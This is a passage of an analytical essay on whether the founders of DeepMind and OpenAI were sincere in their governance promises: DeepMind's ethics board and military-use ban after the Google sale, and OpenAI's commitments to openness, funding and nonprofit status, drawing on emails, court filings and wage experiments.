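Unlike Page and Brin, who kept control of Google and promised to use it well, DeepMind's founders gave up control of their company when they sold it to Google in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had started the London lab in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Before the sale, they reportedly asked Google to accept an ethics and safety board and a ban on military use of their technology. These promises were Google's, so the founders may have been sincere in asking for them even if Google was not sincere in agreeing.

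### What Google agreed to

Neither company has published the sale agreement, so no public document shows the wording of either condition. The evidence for the ethics board is stronger. On the day the sale became public, Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, cited two unnamed people familiar with the deal who said Google had agreed to set up a board to guard against abuse of the technology. Hassabis confirmed this in 2015, when he told the journalist Steven Levy that the board was part of the acquisition agreement and called it an independent advisory committee.

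The evidence for the military ban is press reports and the founders' own statements. TIME reported in August 2024, without giving a source, that DeepMind's leaders had obtained a promise that nobody would ever use their technology for military or surveillance purposes. Without the text of the ban, outsiders can't tell whether it covered every sale to an army or only work on weapons, or whether Google could withdraw it.

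The claim that the founders obtained real legal power comes mainly from an anonymous source. In 2019 The Economist's magazine 1843 reported that Google and DeepMind had signed an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" drafted by London barristers. By this account, the agreement gave the ethics board control of any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind created. Hassabis described a weaker body in January 2016, calling it "an internal board" whose purpose so far was to educate its own members, according to The Guardian's *Whatever happened to the DeepMind AI ethics board Google promised?* (2017).

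Both descriptions could be accurate if the board was to advise at first and take control only once DeepMind had built a general intelligence. But in that case, the board's strongest powers covered a technology that did not yet exist, and Google could sell DeepMind's ordinary products without consulting the board.

Google did not mention the board when it announced the purchase, and the public learned about the board from the leak. That makes it less likely that the founders wanted the conditions for publicity. The promise may still have reassured DeepMind's researchers and investors, who were more likely to hear about it privately.

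### Whether the founders accepted less money

Reports of the price vary. IT Pro's *Google to acquire AI company DeepMind* repeated re/code's figure of $400 million, which Google did not confirm. Efrati reported more than $500 million. 9to5Google's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* gave more than $600 million, and The Guardian gave £400 million (about $660 million at the time).

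The best evidence that the founders turned down a higher offer comes from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind. He told The Guardian that Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms", and that DeepMind chose Google partly because it promised a neutral ethics and safety board. But he said he had not been privy to the details of the negotiations, and he named neither the other bidder nor the amount. Later in the same article, The Guardian dropped his caveat and asked why DeepMind "would turn down higher offers" to get the board.

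Facebook is the most likely rival, since Efrati's headline says Google beat it. Some later accounts say Facebook offered more and would not accept an ethics board, but they rely largely on interviews given years afterwards. Other press reports say Facebook's talks with DeepMind ended in 2013, so it is unclear whether the founders still had a competing offer when they signed.

If the founders did accept less money, that sacrifice is informative under Spence's model, because people who thought the board was only for show would have taken the larger sum. But the size of the sacrifice is unknown, and the founders became rich anyway. Google also had the computing power that DeepMind's research needed, which may have made up for a lower price. Tallinn's account therefore moderately supports the view that the founders cared about oversight, but it can't show how much money they would have given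 up for it.

### A board that met once

DeepMind never published a list of the ethics board's members. The New York Times reported in 2023 that the board first met in August 2015 at the headquarters of Elon Musk's company SpaceX. Musk, the investor Reid Hoffman and senior Google executives attended. Musk had invested in DeepMind, and within months he helped found OpenAI, partly because he feared what DeepMind might do under Google. TIME reported that the board met only once before Google replaced it with the AI Principles.

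If both reports are right, the board had already held its only meeting by January 2016, when Hassabis told The Guardian that it was "progressing very well" and that nothing major enough to announce had happened. The newspaper had asked Google and DeepMind about the board several times since the sale, and this was its only on-the-record answer. A year later, a DeepMind spokesperson said the company needed independent experts from outside AI and that bringing them up to speed took a long time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defended the delay because he thought a body concerned with long-term issues should be set up well rather than quickly. He said he could not think of another small company that had created a way to oversee how its buyer used its inventions.

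Confidential research doesn't explain why DeepMind withheld the board members' names, though it might justify keeping their discussions secret. The lab was more open about a separate panel it created to review its health projects, such as its work with British hospitals. That panel first met in June 2016 and planned to meet four times a year and publish an annual statement. Its members included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet. Suleyman said they would be unpaid and free to speak publicly. Even so, the panel ended after Google announced in November 2018 that it was absorbing DeepMind's health business.

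In October 2017 DeepMind also opened a research unit called Ethics & Society. Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI’s potential impact on society* (2017) noted that this unit was not the promised board, whose members and discussions were still unknown.

Google may have technically kept its promise by setting up a board. A more useful promise would have specified how often the board met, who chose its members, what information they could demand and what happened if Google ignored them. If the founders obtained such terms, nobody has published them, and there is no public sign that anyone used them.

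### Seven years of negotiation

The founders kept seeking stronger terms after the sale. The creation of Alphabet in 2015 raised the possibility that DeepMind could become a separate company within the group. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, Suleyman described a plan to turn DeepMind into a "global interest company". The company would have had independent trustees alongside the directors who ran the business, and Google would have kept rights to use its technology.

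The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had failed. According to the excerpt in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), the founders had considered several arrangements, including a legal structure used by nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control an AI as powerful as the one they hoped to build. On a video call that April, Hassabis told staff that the negotiations were over and that a new ethics board, made up mostly of senior Google executives, would review DeepMind's research and its uses.

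Google has not published its reasons for refusing, but it had a lot of money at stake. DeepMind's British accounts show a loss of £477 million in 2019. That year Alphabet also wrote off about £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. The lab made its first profit in 2020, £44 million on revenue of £826 million, but its revenue came from other companies in the group. Google would have given up control of research it had funded for years, just as that research was becoming important to its products. An independent DeepMind would also have had to keep Google as a customer or find someone else to cover its costs.

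When DeepMind's founders asked for oversight that Google could not overrule, Google refused. That doesn't show that Google lied in 2014. Agreeing to an ethics board is a much smaller concession than giving up control of a subsidiary, and Google may never have promised to give up control.

The negotiations are better evidence of the founders' intentions than a slogan would be, because the founders spent years asking for a legal structure, mostly in private. They could not have been doing this mainly to win public approval. If they had only wanted to look responsible, they could have stopped at the 2014 announcement or published a statement of principles.

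A less flattering explanation is that the founders wanted independence because it would give them more power. According to 1843, all three sat on the ethics board, so the board might have protected their control of the technology as much as the public's interest in it. In Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), Hassabis's biographer Sebastian Mallaby described the common criticism that Hassabis is so consumed with being the person who brings AI to the world that it "distorts DeepMind's mission". The proposal for independent trustees counts against this explanation, because trustees could have overruled the founders as well as Google. It would be stronger evidence if the founders had published the powers they meant the trustees to have.

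### Who could have enforced the 2014 terms

The founders' main difficulty was that they had sold DeepMind to the company they wanted to restrain. Before the sale, they could refuse to sign unless Google accepted their conditions. Afterwards, any promise Google had made to DeepMind was a promise to its own subsidiary, as if Schelling's house buyer had owned the third party who held his bet.

The founders might have avoided this by giving someone Google did not control the right to enforce the terms. They could have placed the technology in a trust that licensed it to Google for civilian use only, or kept a special share with a veto over military contracts. The former shareholders may have had some rights under the sale contract, but no one has reported any attempt to use them. A court would also have struggled to calculate what a former shareholder lost when Google sold software to an army.

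The founders could still threaten to resign. This was a serious threat because Google had bought DeepMind largely for its people, but it weakened as the lab grew and trained others who could do the work. Mallaby told Axios that Hassabis had not always been attached to the Google deal. But Hassabis did not resign when Google refused and the talks failed in 2021, and in 2023 he took charge of Google DeepMind, which combined the lab with Google Brain, Google's other main AI research group. He may have stayed because he thought he could do more good from inside, or because he was unwilling to give up Google's computers and money.

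### The staff letter of May 2024

Nearly 200 people at Google DeepMind, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter dated 16 May 2024 asking the lab's leaders to end the company's military contracts. TIME, which obtained a copy, reported that the signatories did not single out any military but linked to TIME's earlier article on Google's direct contract with Israel's defence ministry, part of Project Nimbus. They wrote that any involvement with the military or weapons manufacturing damaged the lab's position as a leader in ethical AI and conflicted with Google's AI Principles.

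They asked DeepMind's leaders to investigate whether militaries and weapons makers were using Google's cloud services, cut off military users' access to DeepMind's technology, and create a body to prevent such use in future. This body would have closely resembled the ethics board Google had promised ten years earlier. Four people familiar with the matter told TIME that, three months later, Google had done none of this.

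Lila Ibrahim, DeepMind's chief operating officer, answered the letter at a staff meeting in June. According to notes that TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI for weapons or mass surveillance, and that cloud customers had to obey Google's terms of service. The promise TIME attributes to Google in 2014 was much broader, because it covered what anyone did with the technology, not just what DeepMind itself did. Under Ibrahim's version, an army could buy DeepMind's models through Google's cloud business without DeepMind designing anything for it.

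Google said Nimbus was for ministries' ordinary computing and was not directed at "highly sensitive, classified, or military workloads relevant to weapons or intelligence services". One signatory called the statement "specifically unspecific". Several Google workers told TIME that privacy rules limited what the company could see of government customers' activity, so Google might not be able to check whether those customers obeyed its terms.

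The signatories based their case on Google's published AI Principles, not on the unpublished sale agreement. But the principles did not forbid selling AI to armed forces. That April, one employee had told TIME that DeepMind might have been unhappy about defence work in the past, but "this isn't really our decision any more".

### What Hassabis has said, and the Pentagon contract

In February 2025, Hassabis and Manyika defended Google's removal of its ban on weapons work without discussing the terms of the DeepMind sale. Hassabis had asked for a ban on military use in 2014, but by 2025 he was publicly arguing for cooperation with governments on national security. He may have meant the ban when he asked for it and changed his mind as the world changed.

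In April 2026 Google amended a Pentagon contract to allow the use of Gemini, Google DeepMind's AI model, on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, as Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reported, citing The Information. A Google spokesperson said that AI should not be used for mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, according to Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* (2026). But that statement does not limit the Pentagon, because the contract permits any lawful government use.

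Google could still decline to build a particular weapon, even as it gave the military broad access to a general-purpose model. Tom's Hardware also cited a Bloomberg report that the company had withdrawn in February, after an internal ethics review, from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

Staff objected before and after the Pentagon deal. More than 600 employees from DeepMind and other divisions asked Pichai to refuse classified work, AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026) reported on the day Google signed. In May, DeepMind's British workers began a campaign for union recognition, according to Nolan's *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (2026). In IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*, DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori said management had responded by encouraging staff to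 trust the leadership.

Alex Turner, a safety researcher at the lab, resigned over the contract. In *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he recounts sending Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms that Google could have offered the Pentagon instead. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, and by Turner's account nothing came of it before Google signed. Turner warns that readers cannot verify his descriptions of private conversations, and he does not know everything Hassabis may have said to Pichai. His account still suggests that Hassabis had a detailed alternative and either did not push for it or could not get Google to adopt it.

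*Demis Hassabis on the new coming age*, a 2026 commentary, argues that Hassabis sold DeepMind on the condition that nothing like the Pentagon contract would happen. That is a fair reading of the ban TIME describes, but nobody can check it against the sale contract. The commentary also discusses Hassabis's proposal for a US government standards body to oversee companies that build the most advanced models. Such a body could have authority over Google that DeepMind's ethics board never had, but it would answer to the government that had just bought access to Gemini.

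In August 2026 Hassabis gave up daily management of Google DeepMind and became its chairman. He told staff he wanted time to "focus on the big picture", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over running the unit and reports to Pichai, said its mission to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit had not changed.

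## OpenAI's 2015 launch and the promise of openness

OpenAI began as an attempt to stop Google from being the first to build artificial general intelligence. Its founders worked out the plan by email in 2015, and Musk's lawsuit later made much of the correspondence public, so this case has a private record that the Google and DeepMind cases lack. The emails leave out the founders' phone calls and meetings, but the founders wrote the emails years before they had anything to litigate, so the emails are better evidence of their intent than what they have said since.

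### The plan before the launch

On 25 May 2015, Altman, then president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so someone other than Google should do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and expected to attract many of the fifty or so best people in the field. Under his plan, "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit", while the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

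Start-up employees usually get rich by owning shares in what they build, which a nonprofit can't offer. Altman's next proposal, on 24 June, was for a foundation to own the technology and for researchers to receive a competitive salary plus shares in Y Combinator. Their gains would then be "uncorrelated to what they build", which he thought would remove some of the conflict of interest. The arrangement suited Altman, who ran Y Combinator, but it also gave researchers little to gain from steering their inventions towards profit. A founder who secretly planned to sell the technology would more naturally have wanted shares in the lab itself.

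In the same email, Altman called safety "a first-class requirement" and proposed a board of five: Musk, Bill Gates, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and himself. The technology would serve "the good of the world", and the five would decide what that meant in unclear cases. Altman expected "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk answered, "Agree on all". Neither side in the lawsuit disputed that the founders had agreed on safety and on ownership by a foundation, according to the January 2026 court order in FindLaw's *Elon Musk, et al., Plaintiffs, v. Samuel Altman, et al., Defendants*.

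On 20 November Altman sent Musk a more detailed plan for a Delaware nonprofit. Musk, Altman and Sutskever would sit on its board and elect two outsiders to join them. The bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that "potentially compromises the safety of humanity", and the researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. This is the best evidence in the emails that a founder meant to bind the lab, because Altman volunteered the restriction in private and wanted to put it in documents with legal force.

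Musk replied within two hours and did not mention the safety rule. He wanted the lab to be independent of Y Combinator, and he thought that combining Y Combinator shares with a nonprofit salary muddied people's incentives. He wrote that an ordinary company "with a parallel nonprofit" would probably be better. Musk, a donor who later sued OpenAI for abandoning its nonprofit purpose, was thus suggesting a partly for-profit structure three weeks before the launch.

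### An announcement written for recruits

Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, sent Musk a draft of the launch post on 22 November. He thought the post most needed to appeal to the researchers OpenAI wanted to hire. He also hoped to make the discussion about "humanity winning rather than any particular group or company", which he called the best way for OpenAI to become a leading research institution. Musk wanted to reach a wider audience as well, because he saw "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed".

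By 8 December Musk had emailed Altman a new opening for the post, telling him, "The whole point of this release is to attract top talent." This is weaker evidence for the sceptics than it sounds, because Musk was explaining why the first paragraphs needed care, not why the lab should be a nonprofit. Altman had proposed that more than six months earlier. The email does show that Musk expected the nonprofit promise to attract researchers, since he admitted in his draft that "the pay is low compared to what others will offer" and appealed to the lab's goal and structure instead.

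OpenAI (2015) left the admission about pay out of the post it published on 11 December, where the corresponding sentence says that "the work is difficult". Telling applicants that the pay was low would have filtered out people who did not care about the mission, much as education filters workers in Spence's example. But the lab was already competing on pay. Altman told Musk on launch day that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to the whole team, and he asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Wired's 2016 article *Inside OpenAI, Elon Musk's Wild Plan to Set Artificial Intelligence Free* also describes large companies offering the team huge sums once they heard about the project.

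OpenAI promised less openness in the post than its name suggested. It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish papers, blog posts or code, and would share any patents with the world. Because OpenAI only encouraged publishing, a researcher could keep a result private without breaking the promise. But the post did not mention withholding dangerous technology, which Altman had planned for in his November email, so a reader in December 2015 would have expected more openness than the founders had discussed in private.

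### The $1 billion commitment

Brockman and Altman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told Brockman on 22 November that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless" compared with Google and Facebook, and suggested announcing a commitment of $1 billion. "This is real," he wrote. "I will cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

In its launch post, OpenAI said its funders had committed $1 billion. The funders included Musk, Altman, Brockman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud business. OpenAI added in the same sentence that it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction of this in the next few years". That caveat was easy to miss, and Fortune (2015) reported that the backers would spend up to $1 billion.

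According to OpenAI (2024), the nonprofit has raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. That comes to roughly $135 million, or 13.5% of the announced sum. The court order puts Musk's share at about $38 million, including $12.7 million for office space. OpenAI's 2016 tax return (*Form 990*) shows gross receipts of $13.8 million, or 1.4% of the announced sum.

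If the other donors gave $90 million, Musk's guarantee would have required him to contribute about $910 million. He was already worth more than $10 billion, mostly in shares, so he could probably have paid it over time. But he made the guarantee in a private email with no timetable, and he left the board in February 2018. The small early payments match the caveat and do not prove that he was bluffing in 2015. Still, the founders chose the figure for how it would sound, and announcing it required no payment, so a donor who never intended to give the money could have announced the same number.

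### The certificate of incorporation and the missing bylaw

On 8 December, the day Musk and Altman were exchanging drafts, OpenAI filed its certificate of incorporation in Delaware. It later attached the certificate and its bylaws to OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017), which it sent to California's attorney general. The certificate gives the corporation's specific purpose as "to provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It then makes three further statements:

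- "The resulting technology will benefit the public"
- OpenAI "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable"
- OpenAI does not exist for anyone's private gain

The open-source statement has two qualifiers, "seek to" and "when applicable", while the other two statements have none. The certificate does not specify when open source is applicable, so in practice the board decides. A charity does not have to mention open source, so the founders apparently wanted to record openness as an aim while keeping the freedom to depart from it. That fits Altman's June email, in which he expected to discuss what to release and what to withhold.

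The certificate is much stricter about money. It "irrevocably" dedicates the corporation's property to its stated purposes and forbids any of its income or assets to benefit a director, officer or other private person. If the corporation closes, its remaining assets must go to another charity or a government. Tax-exempt charities routinely adopt this language, so it reveals little about these founders. But it gave the attorney general a much firmer basis for a lawsuit than "when applicable" did.

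California requires charities to register with the attorney general within thirty days of first receiving assets. OpenAI reported first receiving assets on 7 January 2016, but the attorney general's office stamped its form on 28 August 2017, more than eighteen months late. The delay may have been an oversight, but it left the official best placed to enforce the certificate with no filing from OpenAI for most of the organization's first two years.

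The bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, do not contain the safety rule that Altman had described to Musk six weeks earlier. Their eleven pages cover elections, meetings, officers, audits, grants and insurance. The board had general control of the corporation and could have stopped a dangerous release, but the bylaws did not require anyone to ask it first. The plan for two outside directors had not been carried out by August 2017, since the form lists only Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, the nonprofit's president, as directors. The safety rule may still have gone into the researchers' employment contracts, which were not part of the filing.

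None of the released emails explains why the rule disappeared. Perhaps the lawyers used a standard template and thought the board's general powers were enough. Altman had proposed the rule himself, and there is no record of anyone rejecting it. Most likely, he meant it in November and by January nobody cared enough to see it through.

The rule would have been a weak constraint anyway, because the directors it restrained could have repealed it. Only the corporation's members can amend the bylaws, and the bylaws make the directors the only members. The rule would also have limited openness by restricting what the lab could release. So the best evidence that Altman wanted to bind OpenAI on safety is also evidence that he never planned to publish everything.

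### Sutskever's email of 2 January 2016

Two days before the bylaws took effect, Musk forwarded a critical message to Altman, Brockman and Sutskever. Its writer, whose name is redacted in the court copy, had noticed OpenAI's founders praising open-source AI in interviews. They warned that this approach might make the world more dangerous and recommended a blog essay on the subject.

Sutskever replied within the hour. He summarised the essay's argument that if there is a "hard takeoff" (a very sudden jump in an AI's abilities), and safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with enough hardware to build the unsafe kind. He did not dispute this, and wrote that as the lab got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in OpenAI meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed,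 but that it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added in brackets that sharing everything was "definitely the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term for recruitment purposes". Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

People have since used the email for opposite purposes. Kantrowitz wrote in TheWrap that the email described open-sourcing as mostly a recruiting ploy. OpenAI published the email in a 2024 post and quoted it to show that Musk had known the mission did not require open-sourcing artificial general intelligence. The post's main text replaces the words about recruitment with an ellipsis.

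Kantrowitz's reading omits that Sutskever's reason for becoming less open was safety, and OpenAI's quotation omits that he favored openness in the meantime because it helped with hiring. Sutskever did not claim that publishing research was good for the public in itself. On this evidence, he meant to publish for some years to attract researchers and to stop when publishing became dangerous.

This supports the sceptics on openness, because the public had heard the founders praise open-source AI without hearing that they expected to become less open. The critic's message may have influenced what Sutskever wrote that morning, but Altman had already written about withholding some work in June and November. Musk's one-word reply is weak evidence that he had thought the matter through. The email does not support the sceptics on the broader promise that everyone would benefit from AI, because Sutskever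 restated that promise in private to three colleagues he had no need to impress.

### What the researchers gave up

Musk still did not think the mission would be enough to attract researchers. In an email of 19 February 2016, which OpenAI later published, he said he wanted the lab to achieve something significant within six to nine months so that "key talent around the world" would take notice. Two days later Brockman wrote to him about pay.

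OpenAI first offered its founding researchers $175,000 a year each. The day after the launch, it raised this to $275,000 and asked each to promise to ignore all counteroffers. The founding package also included 0.25% of Y Combinator's stock. New recruits would get $175,000 and a bonus of about $125,000, which they could take in cash or in Y Combinator or SpaceX stock.

Brockman treated the $125,000 bonus as equivalent to 0.12% of Y Combinator. He assumed that the stock could not be sold for eight years and discounted its future value by 20% for each year, leaving 0.8⁸, or about 16.8%. To match a $125,000 bonus in 2016, the stock would therefore have to be worth $125,000 / 0.168, or about $745,000, eight years later, which Brockman rounded to $750,000. At the same rate, the founding researchers' 0.25% was worth about $260,000 in 2016 and $1.55 million eight years later, though he warned that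 the stock was hard to value.

The email also lists what some researchers were earning or could have earned elsewhere. The table compares those amounts with OpenAI's cash offers and leaves out its stock.

| Researcher | Annual pay or offer elsewhere | OpenAI's cash offer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wojciech Zaremba, founding member | About $1.25 million from Facebook (verbal offer only) | $275,000 | 78% less |
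| John Schulman, founding member | $250,000 from DeepMind | $275,000 | 10% more |
| Ian Goodfellow, candidate | $765,000 at Google, including $600,000 in stock | $275,000 | 64% less |
| Andrew Tulloch, candidate | $800,000 at Facebook, much of it in stock | $300,000 including bonus | 63% less |

Zaremba gave up about $975,000 a year if Facebook's verbal offer was firm. Schulman gave up little or nothing, although he thought he could have negotiated DeepMind up to $300,000. Both would have looked more generous at the original salary of $175,000, which was $75,000 below Schulman's DeepMind offer.

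Zaremba's decision to turn down $975,000 a year is evidence that he himself believed in the lab, because a researcher who cared only about money would probably have gone to Facebook. The mission may have attracted him, but so may the colleagues, the freedom to publish or the Y Combinator stock.

The researchers' pay cut saved the founders money, so it isn't a signal of the founders' sincerity. If a promise persuades a researcher to work for $275,000 instead of $1.25 million, the lab has $975,000 less to raise each year, which an opportunistic founder would welcome as much as a sincere one. The founders' defenders can still point to the researchers' trust, but Sutskever sent his January email only to Musk, Altman and Brockman, so most of the staff couldn't compare it with what they had heard when they joined.

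Sutskever, who described openness as useful for recruitment, was a recruit as well as a founder. Brockman's email refers to the numbers Google "threw at Ilya" when he was deciding whether to leave. Sutskever turned down a lot of money to join the lab, which makes it harder to see him as cynical about its whole purpose.

The savings on the most sought-after researchers did not last. Musk replied to Brockman, "Let's go higher". In 2018 The New York Times reported, citing OpenAI's tax filings, that the lab had paid Sutskever more than $1.9 million in 2016, and Goodfellow more than $800,000 even though he joined only in March. Goodfellow earned at least as much as Brockman thought Google was paying him, and he returned to Google in 2017.

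### Experiments on mission and pay

Sceptics assume that a noble mission lets an employer pay people less. Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, tested this on workers who did not know they were in an experiment. She first posed as a company on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for a few cents. Of the 434 workers, 342 read a message about the company's gifts to charity and 92 did not. Each then named the lowest payment they would accept, up to 30 cents, for a one-minute task. Burbano set the payment at random and gave the task only to workers who had said they would accept that amount, so nobody could gain by overstating their minimum.

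Workers who had read the message asked for 14.0 cents on average, 11% less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for, though the difference was only marginally significant. The best-rated workers responded more strongly. Without the message they asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, and the message removed about 6 cents of that premium.

Her second experiment used a real start-up that was hiring for data entry on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers. Seventy-nine people bid. Those who had read that the start-up wanted to have a positive impact on the community and the environment bid $73.10 on average, and the others bid $130.59, so the message appeared to lower bids by 44%. A few very high bids explain part of this gap, which shrank to about $33 when Burbano excluded the top and bottom 2% of bids and adjusted for the workers' characteristics. The message also mentioned excellent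 customer service, and she could not separate the effect of those words from that of the rest.

The start-up's message was close to pure cheap talk, since it stated a goal without citing a donation, a policy or anything else that an applicant could check. People still offered to work for less, but the mission may not have been the reason. In Burbano's first experiment, workers who took the charity message as a sign that the company treated its staff well asked for about 4 cents less than those who did not. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that some people accept lower pay because they expect a generous employer to treat them fairly.

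In *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility*, Hedblom, Hickman and List (2019) studied who applies for a job. They set up a data-entry firm, advertised in 12 American cities and sent details to 1,103 people who had expressed interest. They offered either $11 or $15 an hour, at random. Some letters also contained four sentences explaining that the firm worked for charities and charged them only what the work cost.

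| Hourly wage | Applied after the plain letter | Applied after the letter with the social mission |
|---|---|---|
| $11 | 30.1% | 38.2% |
| $15 | 40.8% | 49.4% |

Overall, the mission raised applications by 24%, while the extra $4 an hour raised them by 32%. People who had applied after reading about the mission also processed images about 15% faster and made slightly fewer errors. Hedblom and colleagues found that combining money and mission improved recruits' speed by more than the sum of the two separate effects. OpenAI used both when it announced its mission one day and raised salaries the next.

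These results make it plausible that OpenAI's promises helped it hire, but they can't show by how much. Hedblom and colleagues measured applications, not the lowest pay people would accept. Both studies used routine jobs that lasted between a minute and ten days, whereas OpenAI was competing for scientists with offers that reached $1 million a year or more. The scientists' own work was supposed to carry out the mission, which might have made the mission more attractive to them than a data-entry firm's discount for charities. The workers in the experiments also had little time to find out whether their employer kept its word, but an employer that hires people for years has to worry about what they will do if it breaks its word.

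### Whether a useful promise can be sincere

A lab that recruits through openness has a self-interested reason to stay open, since people who joined to publish may leave when they can't. But that reason lasts only as long as the lab depends on those people. A lab guided by Sutskever's concern about safety would probably stay open until its research became dangerous. Either motive would lead a lab to publish freely at first and less later, so OpenAI's later secrecy can't show which one mattered more.

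OpenAI shared much of its work at first. In April 2016 it released Gym, a set of free software tools for testing AI systems, and its researchers published regularly. That year it told the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, that sharing research with the public was "central to the mission" and that it would release software under open-source licences, according to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*. It applied for tax exemption in September 2016, eight months after Sutskever's email. The promise to share research "regularly" left room to withhold some of it, but the IRS was unlikely to guess from this wording that the chief scientist expected the lab to become less open.

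OpenAI was more explicit in an early version of its mission page. It promised not to keep information private "for private benefit", but said that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns". Outsiders could therefore judge later secrecy by asking who gained from it.

Microsoft's $1 billion investment in July 2019 clearly tested the promise of openness. According to the court order on FindLaw, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to commercialise one of its models for a year, during which the model could not be open source. This restriction protected Microsoft's commercial rights rather than public safety, so it is hard to reconcile with the mission page, although OpenAI could argue that the investment paid for research that would benefit everyone. The restriction is weaker evidence of what the founders intended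 in 2015, because by 2019 Musk had left and they had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed.

Brockman had discussed the limits of openness with a journalist as early as March 2016, when a fact checker for Wired sent him questions. He showed Musk his planned answers, which said that giving away research was the best approach in the short term, but that in the longer term it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately. Musk replied, "Sounds good". Founders who wanted to deceive the public about openness would have had little reason to tell a magazine that it might not last. However, Brockman left out the recruiting motive, and he was writing three months after the launch, when the first researchers had already joined.

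The emails support the sceptics' claim that the founders never intended to publish everything indefinitely, but not the claim that openness was a sham from the start. In his answer to Wired, Brockman also wrote that whatever OpenAI decided about publishing, it would be "giving away all the benefits of all of our research" to the world rather than to any one institution. He attached no time limit or safety exception to this broader promise, and OpenAI's nonprofit status was the main legal assurance that it would keep it.

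## OpenAI's promise to stay a nonprofit, and the lawsuit over it

OpenAI's founders began to reconsider its nonprofit status in 2017, less than two years after they announced it, because they had come to think that building artificial general intelligence would take more money than donors would give. Musk sued in 2024 over the changes that followed, and call notes and parts of Brockman's private journal became public through the lawsuit. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late. No court has ruled on whether the founders ever made a binding promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit.

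### What each founder wanted in 2017

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who heard the case in Oakland, set out the undisputed facts in her January 2026 ruling, *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw. By her account, Brockman, Altman and Sutskever seemed to favour adding a for-profit affiliate. She wrote that Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and insisted throughout the talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

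The day after she issued the order, OpenAI published longer extracts from the founders' notes in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), and these give the last phrase a different meaning. On a call in September 2017, Musk said the founders had to work out how to move from a nonprofit to something that was "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something". The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, and a C-corp is an ordinary company. Sutskever did not like pairing the nonprofit with an ordinary company, which would not be "beholden" to the mission. He preferred a new entity that would be. Musk agreed, said the nonprofit should still exist "in some form", and added that he had never heard of a B-corp until Altman mentioned it.

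All four founders were therefore willing to give up a purely nonprofit structure, but they fell out over who would control the new one. OpenAI says Musk demanded a majority of the shares and full control, said he wanted $80 billion to build a city on Mars, and talked about his children controlling artificial general intelligence. OpenAI is a party to the lawsuit, and the published notes don't include those exchanges. But Musk's testimony was similar on the main point. He told the jury that he left after his co-founders decided to start a for-profit and would not grant him a fair share of it, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

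Brockman was also thinking about money. In September 2017 he wrote in his private files that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon", and asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' ability to choose and "the economics". These notes are damaging because he had co-founded a charity whose certificate of incorporation ruled out private gain. They are weaker evidence of what he wanted in December 2015, when he helped launch a lab in which nobody could own shares.

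### Musk's ultimatum and the answers he received

On 20 September 2017 Musk told the others to either start something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit. He wrote that he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay", because otherwise he was a fool giving them free money to create a start-up.

Altman answered the next day, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" Brockman wrote to Shivon Zilis, a Musk employee who acted as his liaison to OpenAI, that he would "like to continue with the non-profit structure". Altman told her he was happy to keep the nonprofit and continue supporting it.

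Musk had asked for a commitment, but these answers describe preferences. A person can be enthusiastic about a structure and change his mind a month later without breaking his word. Still, Musk had just made his money conditional on their staying, so he could reasonably take a friendly reply as a yes.

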